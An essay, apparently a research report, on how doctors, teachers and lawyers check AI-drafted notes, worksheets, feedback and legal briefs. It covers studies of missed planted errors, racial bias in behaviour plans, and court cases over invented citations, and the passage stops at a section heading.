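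*Augmentation or erosion?* describes better evidence from a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. Some of the cases contained cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The median reader found 71% of those cancers when working alone, but only 39% with the AI. Lack of knowledge can't explain the drop, because the readers had the skill to find many of the cancers they missed with the AI, though it may explain some of the misses when they worked alone. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

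Biro and colleagues proposed another possible explanation, vigilance decrement, which is the decline in attention when a person monitors something that is rarely wrong. If it contributes, clinicians should miss more errors late in a session than early on, and more when errors are rare than when they are common. Testing this would require varying where the errors fall or how many there are. Biro's doctors all saw four faulty drafts among 18, so the study could not compare rare and frequent errors.

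The Lahore result doesn't fit this explanation well. Doctors in the flawed group were misled even though they had only six cases and half of the advice was wrong, conditions very different from monitoring a reliable machine for a long time. Wrong AI advice can therefore do harm without vigilance decrement, although vigilance decrement may add to the harm in ordinary work, where conditions are much more likely to produce it. In a pilot of AI-drafted notes discussed in a Medical Economics commentary (2026), 94.7% were free of serious errors, so a doctor would read about 18 notes without a serious error for each one that has one. Short experiments with many errors may understate how much attention declines under those conditions.

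Automation bias would lead doctors to accept a draft because they trust the system behind it. Like the other two explanations, it could explain why Biro's doctors missed errors. But it also predicts that people do worse with wrong AI output than with none, as the breast-screening readers did. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered their accuracy well below its level without AI.

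It also predicts that doctors who trust AI more will check it less. Biro's survey can't test this well, since nearly all the doctors trusted the drafts and nearly all missed something. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey published in October 2026, health professionals reported checking an average of about 70% of AI-drafted content line by line. As predicted, those who trusted the tools more checked less, while those who had come across errors before checked more. But some of the less thorough checkers may have learned which passages were usually safe to skim, and the survey could not distinguish them from the complacent ones.

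Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and it doesn't require any special trust in machines. A doctor who reads "stomach virus" before thinking about the child's symptoms may interpret the vomiting as confirmation and give too little weight to the thirst. Biro and colleagues also mention the related habits of assuming that the AI's answer matches one's own and failing to see other diagnoses after reading a plausible one.

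If anchoring is at work, a wrong answer should mislead doctors no matter who wrote it. Gaube and colleagues tested this in 2021 by giving physicians diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) notes that people had written all of the advice. Inaccurate advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount under either label. This counts against a bias specific to machines and is consistent with anchoring, but also with a general readiness to defer to anyone who sounds competent.

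If anchoring is the cause, doctors should also catch more errors when they write down their own view before seeing the draft. Neither Biro nor the Lahore researchers assigned some doctors to do that, so we can't tell from their results whether the cause was anchoring or automation bias. Anchoring on a diagnosis is also not a natural explanation for why at least 13 doctors missed the misspelled drug name. It seems more likely that they were reading for the general sense and not looking closely at each word.

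Doctors probably miss errors for more than one reason. The evidence is good enough to rule out lack of knowledge or the rarity of errors as the sole cause. It doesn't show how many of the remaining misses are due to trust in the machine and how many to the influence of an answer already on the screen.

### Are omissions harder to see?

*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), suggests that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. It reports that invented content appeared in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-drafted notes, while the notes left out clinically relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Researchers rated 44% of the invented sentences as capable of causing major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Clinicians also leave things out, and in one direct comparison they did so more often than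 the AI.

Fox and colleagues report that the doctors in Biro's study caught roughly the same share of omissions as of false statements, between a quarter and a third. If omissions were harder to see, the doctors should have missed more of them. Fox and colleagues cautiously conclude that human reviewers do miss omissions, but no more often than they miss false statements.

Four errors are a small basis for that conclusion. The omissions were presumably the blood clot and the diabetic emergency, and at least the second wasn't a pure omission. The draft failed to recognise the emergency, but it also gave advice about stomach viruses, which a doctor could see and object to. Biro's results provide little evidence about purer omissions, such as the missing question about a rash in the reply to the feverish girl's mother.

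The evidence that omissions are harder to catch than added or altered statements is much clearer when the reviewer is an AI model. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was sound, and the other had a single fact removed or a single statement added or altered. They asked a GPT-family model to assess the notes against the transcripts, using eight different set-ups. When a statement had been added or altered, the model rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of the pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Two of the set-ups showed the same gap when repeated with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

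Fox and colleagues argue that an omission gives the model nothing to examine. In support of this, detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The hardest omissions to detect were facts missing from their proper place but mentioned elsewhere, for instance when a note no longer recorded an examination finding but cited it in the conclusion. Doctors may notice omissions more easily than these models because they know from experience what a complete note or reply should contain. But the models had a full transcript to compare with the note, and a doctor reviewing a reply has no equivalent.

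Two experiments with clinicians suggest that people can also take an AI system's silence as reassurance. The breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study overlooked cancers that the AI had failed to mark. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians' treatment decisions without AI, with inaccurate AI predictions, and with those predictions withheld. Withholding the predictions restored part of the accuracy lost to them. But clinicians were then more likely to leave a patient who needed treatment untreated than when they worked without AI. This happened only among clinicians new to AI.

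Neither experiment involved a written draft, but a doctor might likewise take a reply that contains no warning as a sign that there is nothing to worry about.

A direct test would be to give clinicians two versions of the same draft, one with a fact stated wrongly and the other with that fact removed, and compare how often they caught each error. Fox and colleagues have released their note pairs for anyone to use, but almost all the published results on them so far come from machines.

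## How teachers judge whether AI material suits their pupils

A teacher reviewing an AI-drafted worksheet usually knows the children who will use it, whereas the doctors who missed Biro's planted errors were answering invented patients. Much of the teacher's review is judging whether the worksheet will work with those children. Fit means how well a draft matches the pupils, including their reading level, what they have already learnt, the curriculum they follow and what they are like as a class.

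An accurate draft can still be unsuitable for the pupils who will use it. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems* (2026) cites studies in which teachers asked AI systems to adjust the reading level of maths problems and to fix unrealistic numbers, such as $100 for a bottle of water. Clinicians also adapt drafts to local practice, but a surgeon who converts dollars to rupees is thinking of Indian patients in general, while a teacher may be thinking of one particular pupil.

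### Who reads the text, and when a teacher can still correct it

An error costs less if the teacher is in the room when it comes to light. That depends on the kind of material.

| AI draft | Does the pupil read it? | Can the teacher still correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson plan | Usually not | Yes, while teaching the lesson |
| Worksheet | Yes | Yes in class, but not until later if it goes home |
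| Exam question | Yes | Only by an announcement in the exam, or by adjusting marks afterwards |
| Feedback on a pupil's work | Yes, often alone | Only if the pupil asks or the teacher rereads it |
| Tutoring message | Yes, within seconds | A tutor can send a correction, but the class teacher may never see the chat |
| Support plan for a disabled pupil | Often not, though parents and staff do | Rarely in a lesson, because the plan shapes months of support |

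Many of the educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) used AI only for fixed material that they could review before pupils saw it. One said they expected errors and so "always double check". When a teacher sets up a chatbot for pupils to use directly, the teacher can't review its replies first. *EduWild* (2026) classifies the ways these chatbots fail, which include giving explanations that are too advanced and praising a pupil for writing that 7 × 8 = 54.

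*Beyond Text* (2025) describes some schoolteachers as "surprisingly uncritical" of what Anthropic's Claude produced for them. While experimenting, one teacher produced an animation of a chain reaction in which dominoes fell without touching one another. She thought pupils could learn from such mistakes, but they can do so only if somebody notices them.

### What teachers say they check

*When the prompting stops*, by Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson, gives the fullest account of how teachers review AI material. It draws on interviews with 57 secondary school teachers, 27 in Australia and 30 in Sweden, and describes how they reviewed, repaired and sometimes replaced the material. Mishra (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools*, pointed out that all 57 had used AI tools and felt confident about using them in future.

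Duggan's *Teachers spend ‘ironic’ amount of time re-working AI material* reports that teachers complained mostly about poor fit, and often found AI content "not sophisticated enough" for the local curriculum. A Legal Studies teacher in the Australian state of Victoria got exam questions with task words that never appear in the Victorian exam. The drafts also missed the state curriculum's own definitions of the principles of justice. Another teacher said that AI's general lesson plans needed a lot of modification because they did not account for the students, the school or its rules.

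Some teachers called their work on AI drafts "tweaking" or "fiddling around". Others called it "negotiating", or said they had gone "back to using myself only". Selwyn and colleagues stress that in much of this work, teachers were using their experience of what had worked before to predict how a particular class would respond to a draft, rather than checking its accuracy.

These teachers are confident users describing their own habits, and they can report only the faults they noticed. Many were also suspicious of colleagues who claimed to "lift and shift" AI material straight into lessons, so they evidently didn't believe everyone reworked it.

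*Fixing teachers' problems?* (Ljungqvist, Sonesson and Selwyn, 2026), a companion paper on the Swedish interviews, argues that nobody can reduce this kind of knowledge to training data. That seems right for a teacher's sense of how one group will behave on a Friday afternoon, but it is less convincing for the Victorian exam, whose task words are in published documents. The Legal Studies teacher tried and failed to teach the tool the local rules, but a 2026 model given those documents would probably do better.

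Primary teachers gave a similar account in a more positive study. In *Embedding AI in Lesson Planning*, Carson, Benfield and Anderson (2026) followed 15 teachers at five English primary schools for two terms. The teachers planned lessons with ChatGPT and several education tools, and their average planning time fell from 10 hours a week to 4.75. They typically took an outline from the AI and adapted it. "It doesn't know my class," one subject leader said, adding that the value lay in how she shaped the AI's output.

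All five schools belong to one trust, which employs two of the three researchers. The study had no comparison group, and the hours are the teachers' own estimates. Some of the other figures are puzzling, since 95% of 15 teachers is not a whole number. Nobody counted the errors in the plans before or after the teachers adapted them.

One new teacher in the study instead used the AI's output to check her own plan. She felt less anxious because she could see whether she had covered everything. This check could reveal omissions in her plan, but only if the AI's output included the missing material.

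New teachers reported saving the most time, up to seven hours a week, while experienced colleagues tended to save three to five. Mishra worries that novices don't know enough to see what needs fixing. The difference in time saved is consistent with that worry, but new teachers may have saved more because they spent longer on the work to begin with. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomised trial in which pupils whose teachers had access to an AI assistant felt less motivated to learn, and pupils of the weaker teachers also scored lower on final exams. Poor checking is only one possible cause, because the trial tested access to the assistant and not the quality of review.

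### A worksheet that fits the class and is wrong

A teacher might ask an AI for a worksheet on the planets for her class of nine-year-olds. The draft is at the right reading level, uses the words they learnt last week and ends with a harder question for the three pupils who always finish early. But it includes the false claim that Mercury is the hottest planet because it is closest to the Sun. Venus is the hottest because its thick atmosphere traps heat.

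The worksheet suits the pupils by every test. The teacher could spend ten minutes enlarging the print and rewording the last question without learning anything about Venus. To check what the worksheet says about the planet, she needs to know the fact already or look it up, and knowing the children doesn't help her do that.

Fit and accuracy are better treated as separate checks, even though a false worksheet suits no class. A teacher judges fit from what she knows about her pupils, but she verifies facts against a source. If one word covered both, a teacher who had judged the fit but not verified the facts could honestly say that she had checked the sheet.

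A 2019 study by Schroeder and colleagues, which predates generative AI, found that teachers adapting ready-made resources mostly changed them to suit their pupils' needs and abilities and to engage them. They were less concerned with improving the quality or diversity of the content.

Explicit criteria may help direct teachers' attention to the content. In *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (2024), trainees who assessed ChatGPT's teaching material against set criteria criticised its correctness as well as its clarity. They found its list of pupils' misconceptions about energy very incomplete and partly nonsense, and said they needed the research literature to get a proper picture. How many faults they missed is unknown.

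### What a reviewer would need to notice in a lesson plan

A lesson plan can be accurate and suit the class but still not challenge the pupils enough. For *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (2025), Trust, Maloy and colleagues had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot write 310 plans in August 2024. The plans were for Massachusetts's eighth-grade civics curriculum, for pupils aged about 13. The requests were short, like those most teachers in a group of ten local history teachers said they would write.

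The researchers sorted the plans' 2,230 activities by Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of thinking skills that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. About 90% of the activities called for lower-order thinking (remembering, understanding or applying), including 45% that called for remembering. Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson changed little, although it did cut Gemini's share of remembering activities from 61% to 43%. The share that asked pupils to create something didn't rise.

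Only 6% of the activities had any multicultural content, and nearly all of that was a brief addition to the standard account. For instance, plans on the Civil War and civil rights covered the constitutional amendments that ended slavery and extended rights, but left out Frederick Douglass and Ida B. Wells.

A reviewer would have trouble seeing some of this. Many activities used the word "analyze" when pupils would only have had to explain something, so skimming for ambitious verbs would mislead a teacher. She would notice that Douglass was missing only if she thought of him herself.

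Some recall work is necessary, because pupils have to know what a court does before they can judge a ruling. How much multicultural content a civics course needs is partly a question of values. The study had no teacher-written plans for comparison, so it can't show that the chatbots did worse than teachers would have. The percentages describe what a reviewer would need to notice. No teacher reviewed the plans for use in a class, so the study can't show what teachers would notice, or whether they would replace half the activities or use the plans as they stand.

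### What teachers and tutors change before a pupil reads it

Software logs give a more direct view of how teachers review AI drafts. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 117 school and university teachers handled 1,349 pieces of AI-drafted feedback on short written answers, using a platform called Tutoria. The teachers first marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. GPT-4 or, later, DeepSeek-V3 then drafted a comment, which the teacher could send unchanged, edit or rewrite.

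The teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged, and 57 of the 117 never edited one. When they edited, they mostly shortened the drafts, from an average of 48 words to 41. They also tended to replace explanations with plainer verdicts. One teacher replaced congratulations on a correct answer with a comment that the answer was generic and incomplete. Another added a warning about plagiarism, though nothing available to the model suggested any.

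"Never edited" may be less worrying than it sounds. Teachers reviewed about 11 drafts each on average, but the number varied widely, and a teacher who reviewed only two good drafts and changed neither would count as never editing. The teachers had also given the model their own verdict on each answer, so it had less room for error. As with clinicians, a teacher who left a draft unchanged may have read it carefully or not at all.

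The best-documented check on AI messages to children took place in a trial by Google and Eedi, a British maths platform, in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes how 17 experienced tutors supervised LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained for teaching. The pupils were aged 13 to 15 and came from five secondary schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, a chat could open. LearnLM drafted each message in the chat, and a tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it.

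LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged. They edited the other 926, often by only a few words, and many of these edits were judgements about what suited a particular pupil at that moment. The most common reason, behind 44.3% of the edits, was pacing. LearnLM's drafts continued with probing questions after a pupil had found the answer, when the tutors could tell that the pupil had had enough. One tutor replaced a request for the pupil to explain a correct answer with the explanation itself. Another 33.6% of the edits clarified facts or context, and 19.5% changed the tone, for example by removing an emoji.

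After the trial, tutors reviewed the edited messages and found five factual errors, including a draft that gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. The researchers present the five as 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts. But the review seems to have covered only the 926 edited messages, so it would have missed any errors in the 2,691 sent unchanged. The count therefore includes only errors that tutors caught, and the share they missed is unknown.

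LearnLM's drafts may well have contained few errors, because the questions had definite answers and the platform gave LearnLM an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong choice. Pupils in supervised LearnLM chats later answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after chats with a tutor alone. The uncertainty range for that difference runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so there may be no difference. Tutors reviewed every LearnLM message before pupils saw it, so the trial doesn't show what their review added.

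### When researchers give teachers a wrong mark

Teachers seem to trust AI comments more than AI marks. In the survey reported in *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), 18% of secondary teachers called the AI's feedback incorrect or misleading, and another 24% called it vague or unhelpful. Even so, many treated the comments as a useful first draft, but they often disregarded or adjusted the scores.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested teachers with planted errors. The sample was more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark and entered their own mark. The researchers randomly varied whether the wrong mark was too harsh or too generous, and whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system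 or a person.

Silicon Canals describes the version in which the suggested mark was too harsh. Four of the exercise's five parts were already ticked as correct, so it deserved eight out of ten, but the suggested mark was five. Teachers' own marks were 22% further from the correct one when the suggestion was labelled as AI's than when it was labelled as a human's. For example, if they marked one point too low on average after a human's suggestion, they would mark 1.22 points too low after the AI's. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no measurable difference.

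Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation, because the teachers had everything they needed on the screen. Anchoring on the first number they saw should have affected both groups equally, so the additional shortfall points to the AI label itself. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, wrong advice misled physicians by a similar amount under either label. It isn't clear why the label mattered only for harsh marks, which are the errors that harm the pupil.

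The experiment compared two labels, so it can't show how the teachers would have marked without a suggestion. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered survey experiment, includes a group that gets no suggestion, but it too is about grades.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* comes closer to testing how teachers judge suitability. In this randomised experiment, trainee teachers read classroom scenarios along with AI recommendations, some of which sounded professional but were wrong for the situation. Trainees who had to make their own judgement first were less likely to follow the misleading recommendations, as anchoring would predict. But the trainees were choosing a plan and a reason for it, which is a different task from finding one bad sentence in a finished worksheet.

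There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted worksheets, lesson plans or written feedback and then counted how many of these errors teachers removed. Researchers could give each teacher a dozen worksheets for a class they teach. Most would be sound, but one might contain a factual error, another might leave out a safety instruction, and a third might require a method the class hasn't learnt. The researchers would then check whether each fault remained in the version the teacher was ready to hand out. A second group of teachers would get the same worksheets labelled as a colleague's work. A third group would write their own, to show how many errors teachers make without AI. If teachers mainly check whether material suits their class, they should catch the unfamiliar method far more often than the factual error, especially outside their own subject.

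### Bias that no single plan reveals

Even a teacher who caught every planted error could miss a fault that shows only when drafts are compared. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, looked for one in behaviour plans, which set out how staff should respond to a disruptive or aggressive pupil. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes the test. The researchers gave MagicSchool, a tool for teachers, and Google's Gemini the same description of a struggling, aggressive pupil 100 times. The pupil had a name that Americans tend to associate with white people in 50 of the requests, and with Black people in the other 50.

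Gemini's plan for "Annie" recommended calm responses that would not escalate the situation. The plan for "Lakeesha" called for "immediate" responses, and the one for "Kareem" didn't mention positive reinforcement. Robbie Torney, who runs the organisation's AI programmes, read the plans for the Black-coded names and at first thought they were "pretty good". Prothero (2025) reports in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* that the differences appeared only when Torney compared that whole set with the other set.

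A teacher would struggle to notice this kind of racial difference in the plans she requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool recommends positive reinforcement in 80% of plans for white pupils and 50% of plans for Black pupils. If she requested one plan for a white pupil and one for a Black pupil, the two would match on this point half the time. In 40% of cases only the white pupil's plan would include it, and in 10% only the Black pupil's would. Even when the plans did differ, she could easily attribute that to differences between the two children.

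Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the finding, though Google switched off its shortcut for behaviour strategies while it ran more tests. The two news accounts quote examples but give no rates, so the size of the difference is unclear. MagicSchool tells teachers to leave out pupils' names, which would remove the cue that this test used. A teacher could roughly repeat the test by changing only the name and asking again, but one pair of answers would prove little. A school district or the company is better placed to run it a hundred times.

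Common Sense Media also advises against using AI to write individualized education programs, the American documents that set out the support a disabled pupil will receive. In *AI Teacher Assistants*, the organization explains that such a plan has to draw on several sources over a long period, while the tools work from limited information. Torney told Prothero that the results can look misleadingly polished. There seems to be no study of how well teachers review AI drafts of these plans, although some teachers already use AI to draft goals for them.

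Errors in AI marking can be hidden in the same way. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared AI and human marks on handwritten university exams. The marks had a correlation of 0.97, so the AI ranked the students almost exactly as the human marker did, but its marks were 0.68 higher on average. Correlation doesn't measure a shift like this, because adding the same amount to every mark doesn't change the ranking. On a single script, a difference of this size would look like ordinary disagreement between markers, but it could move a student over a grade boundary.

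Sometimes the problem lies in a series of drafts for one child. Torney gives the example of AI tools that simplify texts for weak readers. A single easier text may be right for a struggling reader, and a careful teacher would approve it. But if the same pupil gets easier texts all year, she won't reach her classmates' reading level. Her teacher could notice this by looking over a term's worksheets together, which she wouldn't do when approving the next one.

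## How lawyers verify AI drafts against the sources

Courts publish their judgments, so a lawyer can compare an AI draft with the judgments it relies on. This gives her an advantage over a doctor who has only a patient's message and a patchy record. If an error about the law reaches a court, she could usually have found it, and the court's order often shows which part of the check she skipped.

### One citation, four steps

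A citation can be wrong in several ways. The case may not exist, or it may not contain the quotation. Even if it does, it may not support the lawyer's point, or a later court may have overturned it.

*Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), a California Court of Appeal decision, contains examples of most of these. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued two property owners over pay, lost, and appealed. Her lawyer used ChatGPT on the appeal briefs. One brief cited *Regency Health Services v. Superior Court*, a 1998 case, and quoted it as saying that judges should refuse to postpone a hearing when a party only wants a procedural advantage.

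A lawyer verifying that citation first looks the case up, which takes seconds with free online tools. *Regency* is a real case, so the citation passes this check. The same check would have exposed another citation in the brief, *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual*, which the court concluded was apparently invented.

Next, the lawyer searches the judgment for the quoted words. They do not appear in *Regency*. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were invented, although most of the cases they were attributed to are real. A lawyer who checked only that each case existed would have removed a few citations and filed nearly all the false quotations.

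The third step is to read enough of the judgment to see whether it supports the point. *Regency* has nothing to do with postponements. The brief also cited *Peake v. Underwood* for the rule that a party can be penalised for asking a second time for a ruling without trial, with no new facts or law. It quoted nothing from *Peake* that a lawyer could search for. A lawyer skimming *Peake* might think it fits because it concerns penalties for a frivolous filing, but the filing was of a different kind and the judgment doesn't discuss repeated requests.

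This step is necessary even when a quotation is accurate. Judges often set out a party's argument before rejecting it, and a dissenting judge's words can look much like the majority's out of context. A draft can therefore quote a case word for word in support of something the court rejected.

The last step is to check whether the case is still good law. The judgment can't show this, because any decision overturning it came later. Lawyers use a citator, a database that lists later decisions citing a case and flags those that reversed or weakened it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that commercial citators come with paid research subscriptions. Free Law Project, the American non-profit that published the article, is still building a free one. A lawyer without a subscription can usually do the first three steps without paying, but the fourth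 may take much longer.

Hicks also describes a fault that the four steps wouldn't catch. In tests of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every citation in such a brief can be perfect, and only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice a dropped argument.

The later steps seem to be getting more important. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the problem now often appears as "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases". These are harder to recognise than fake cases.

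In *Fletcher*, the court listed 16 invented quotations in a lawyer's brief, 15 attributed to court decisions and one to the other side's brief. It also listed five false statements. One was that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* had reversed a penalty imposed under a particular statute, when it had upheld one. A lawyer who searched *Lewis* for the statute would have found it, and might well have approved the citation without reading how the case ended. Another false statement was that the opponent had never served a formal motion, which a lawyer would have had to check against the case file. The court fined the lawyer $2,500.

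Elrod's remark is based on experienced judges' observations, not a count. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) analysed court decisions up to mid-December 2025 and found that fabricated citations were still the most common type, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. But a case that doesn't exist is the easiest fault to notice and prove, so subtler faults are probably more common than that ranking suggests.

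### What the court database counts

The decisions in that analysis came from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, a French business school. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI, usually fake citations, and some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

In May 2026, Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* put the total at more than 1,400 and quoted Charlotin as saying that new decisions had levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 on 23 November. There were 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth.

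Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, so they don't show how well professionals review AI drafts. Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 American entries, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

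An entry doesn't always mean a court punished someone. Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries, and some of the others were warnings.

These figures can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many faulty AI drafts lawyers corrected before filing. The database also omits errors that the lawyer, the opponent and the judge all missed. So the 587 entries could be rare lapses in a profession that mostly checks its work, or a small part of a much larger number. Charlotin leans towards the first view and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". His comment is fair, but it only covers the failures that were exposed.

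The fall during 2026 is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the fourth quarter continues at the pace of its first eight weeks, it will end with about 200 cases, a little over half the third quarter's total, though Charlotin will probably find more decisions from those weeks later. He mostly attributes the fall to better AI models and tools. If that is right, the number of cases could halve without lawyers checking any more carefully. It would also fall if the remaining errors were harder for opponents and judges to spot, as Elrod's remark suggests they may be.

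UNSW's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025) examined 520 cases of AI misuse in legal proceedings in ten jurisdictions between January 2023 and September 2025. Australia had 87, second only to the United States. Like the previous count, this one includes only cases that came to light.

### A brief that nobody read

The individual court orders are more informative than the totals, because judges often make lawyers explain under questioning what they did and didn't check.

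According to the opinion published by FindLaw, Noland's lawyer said he wrote the first drafts of the briefs himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and then ran the enhanced versions through other AI tools to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them.

The lawyer didn't read the AI's version of his drafts, so he never got as far as verifying it. Reading it might have helped him more than it helps most reviewers, because he had written the originals and could have noticed quotations he hadn't put there. A doctor who was in the room can likewise notice that a note describes an examination she didn't do. Reading alone wouldn't have shown him that the quotations were false, but it would have given him a reason to open the cases. He told the court he hadn't known that AI tools invent legal sources, though, so he might have been pleased with the new quotations and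 not checked them.

The lawyer tried to check his work with other AI tools, but a second AI tool verifies a quotation only if it compares it with the judgment. Whatever these tools did, the opening brief still had 21 invented quotations when it reached the court.

The court fined him $10,000 and ordered him to give his client a copy of the opinion. It also said that the lawyer responsible for any filing must personally have read and verified every citation in it, whether the citation came from AI or elsewhere. Under that rule, a partner can't rely on a junior colleague's assurance that the citations are fine.

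### An outline that nobody checked

In the other case, several lawyers handled the text. *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 order from the federal court for central California, concerns an insurance dispute in which two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the same client. The firms wanted to see documents that the insurer said were confidential. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to handle that part of the case, and he asked both sides for a further brief.

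A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to produce an outline for the brief that included legal research, and sent it to K&L Gates. The lawyers there worked the material into the brief. They didn't know it came from AI and didn't ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist.

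Unlike Noland's lawyer, the K&L Gates lawyers must have read at least some of the text, since they built a brief around it. The order doesn't say why neither firm verified the research, but the handover is a likely explanation. A lawyer who receives research from a colleague at another firm may assume that the colleague has opened the cases, while the colleague may regard an outline as rough material that somebody will check later. Telling the recipients that AI had produced the outline would have removed the first assumption. Wilner wrote that sending it without disclosing the use of AI had put the other lawyers "in harm's way", but he also faulted them for not checking the research.

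Wilner couldn't confirm two of the citations, so he emailed the lawyers. That same day, K&L Gates sent a new version without those two, and an associate thanked him for catching them. The new version still contained about half a dozen other AI errors, which Wilner considered worse than what had happened before.

Wilner had looked up some of the 27 cases because he wanted to read them, and he couldn't find two of them. The lawyers treated his email as a list of corrections. But when a reader who isn't checking systematically finds two invented cases, it is sensible to conclude that the research is unreliable and that all 27 need checking.

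Wilner disregarded the briefs, refused the client's request for the documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He didn't penalise any individual lawyer, and he acknowledged that the client would suffer for her lawyers' mistake although she had done nothing wrong.

### Corrections that leave the false law in place

Other lawyers have made the smallest correction that would answer the complaint. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January 2026, the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and legal rules. The next day, the lawyer responsible admitted that he had revised the brief with an AI tool and hadn't verified its citations. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false accounts of the cases, so the defendants had to write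 to the court again.

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill summarises, a lawyer deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had been cited to support. The court called this a cover-up.

Each of these repairs deals with one step of the check. Deleting an invented case leaves only real cases in the brief, and removing quotation marks means it no longer misquotes anyone. But both briefs still relied on law that the lawyer had never found in a real judgment, and the repairs had removed the feature that made this fault easy to spot. A careless correction can therefore make a filing harder to check.

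Some lawyers fail to correct false citations even after being told about them. Scientific American reports that an Alabama lawyer, told that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised that it wouldn't happen again and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

Lack of training doesn't explain the Delaware case. According to Brinsa, more than 200 people at his firm had received training, the firm had an AI policy, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. He had to pay $2,500 personally, while the firm was not penalized.

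### Law students and "verification drift"

*Borderline disaster* (Alimardani, 2025), a study at the University of Wollongong in Australia, gives one account of how people who know the risks still stop checking. It examined what law students did when they were allowed to use generative AI in an assignment. The students were taking an elective on law and emerging technologies (University of Wollongong, *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale*). They had to write a submission to government on the legal and ethical problems of self-driving vehicles, and to back up anything the AI produced with credible sources (Gaskell, *Why Students Struggle To Use AI Responsibly*).

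The students received instruction on why to verify AI output and feedback on their use of the tools, but a notable share still handed in invented or inaccurate material.

LSJ's *The Siren's Song of GenAI* describes the pattern as "verification drift", in which a person starts out cautious but comes to trust the AI because its answers are so polished. Even an alert reviewer can decide, perhaps without noticing, that opening the judgment is no longer worth the trouble, whereas vigilance decrement depends on fading attention. The article also notes that verification is tiring and slow, and can take more time than the AI saved.

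Drift is a plausible explanation for the students' errors, but not the only one. A student short of time might hand in the same invented source without ever having meant to check it. Practising lawyers also have much stronger reasons to check than the students, who were writing for a mark and had no client to harm or judge to answer to. But the students knew that a lecturer interested in AI errors would read their work, and some still left the errors in.

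### Lawyers for poor and accused clients

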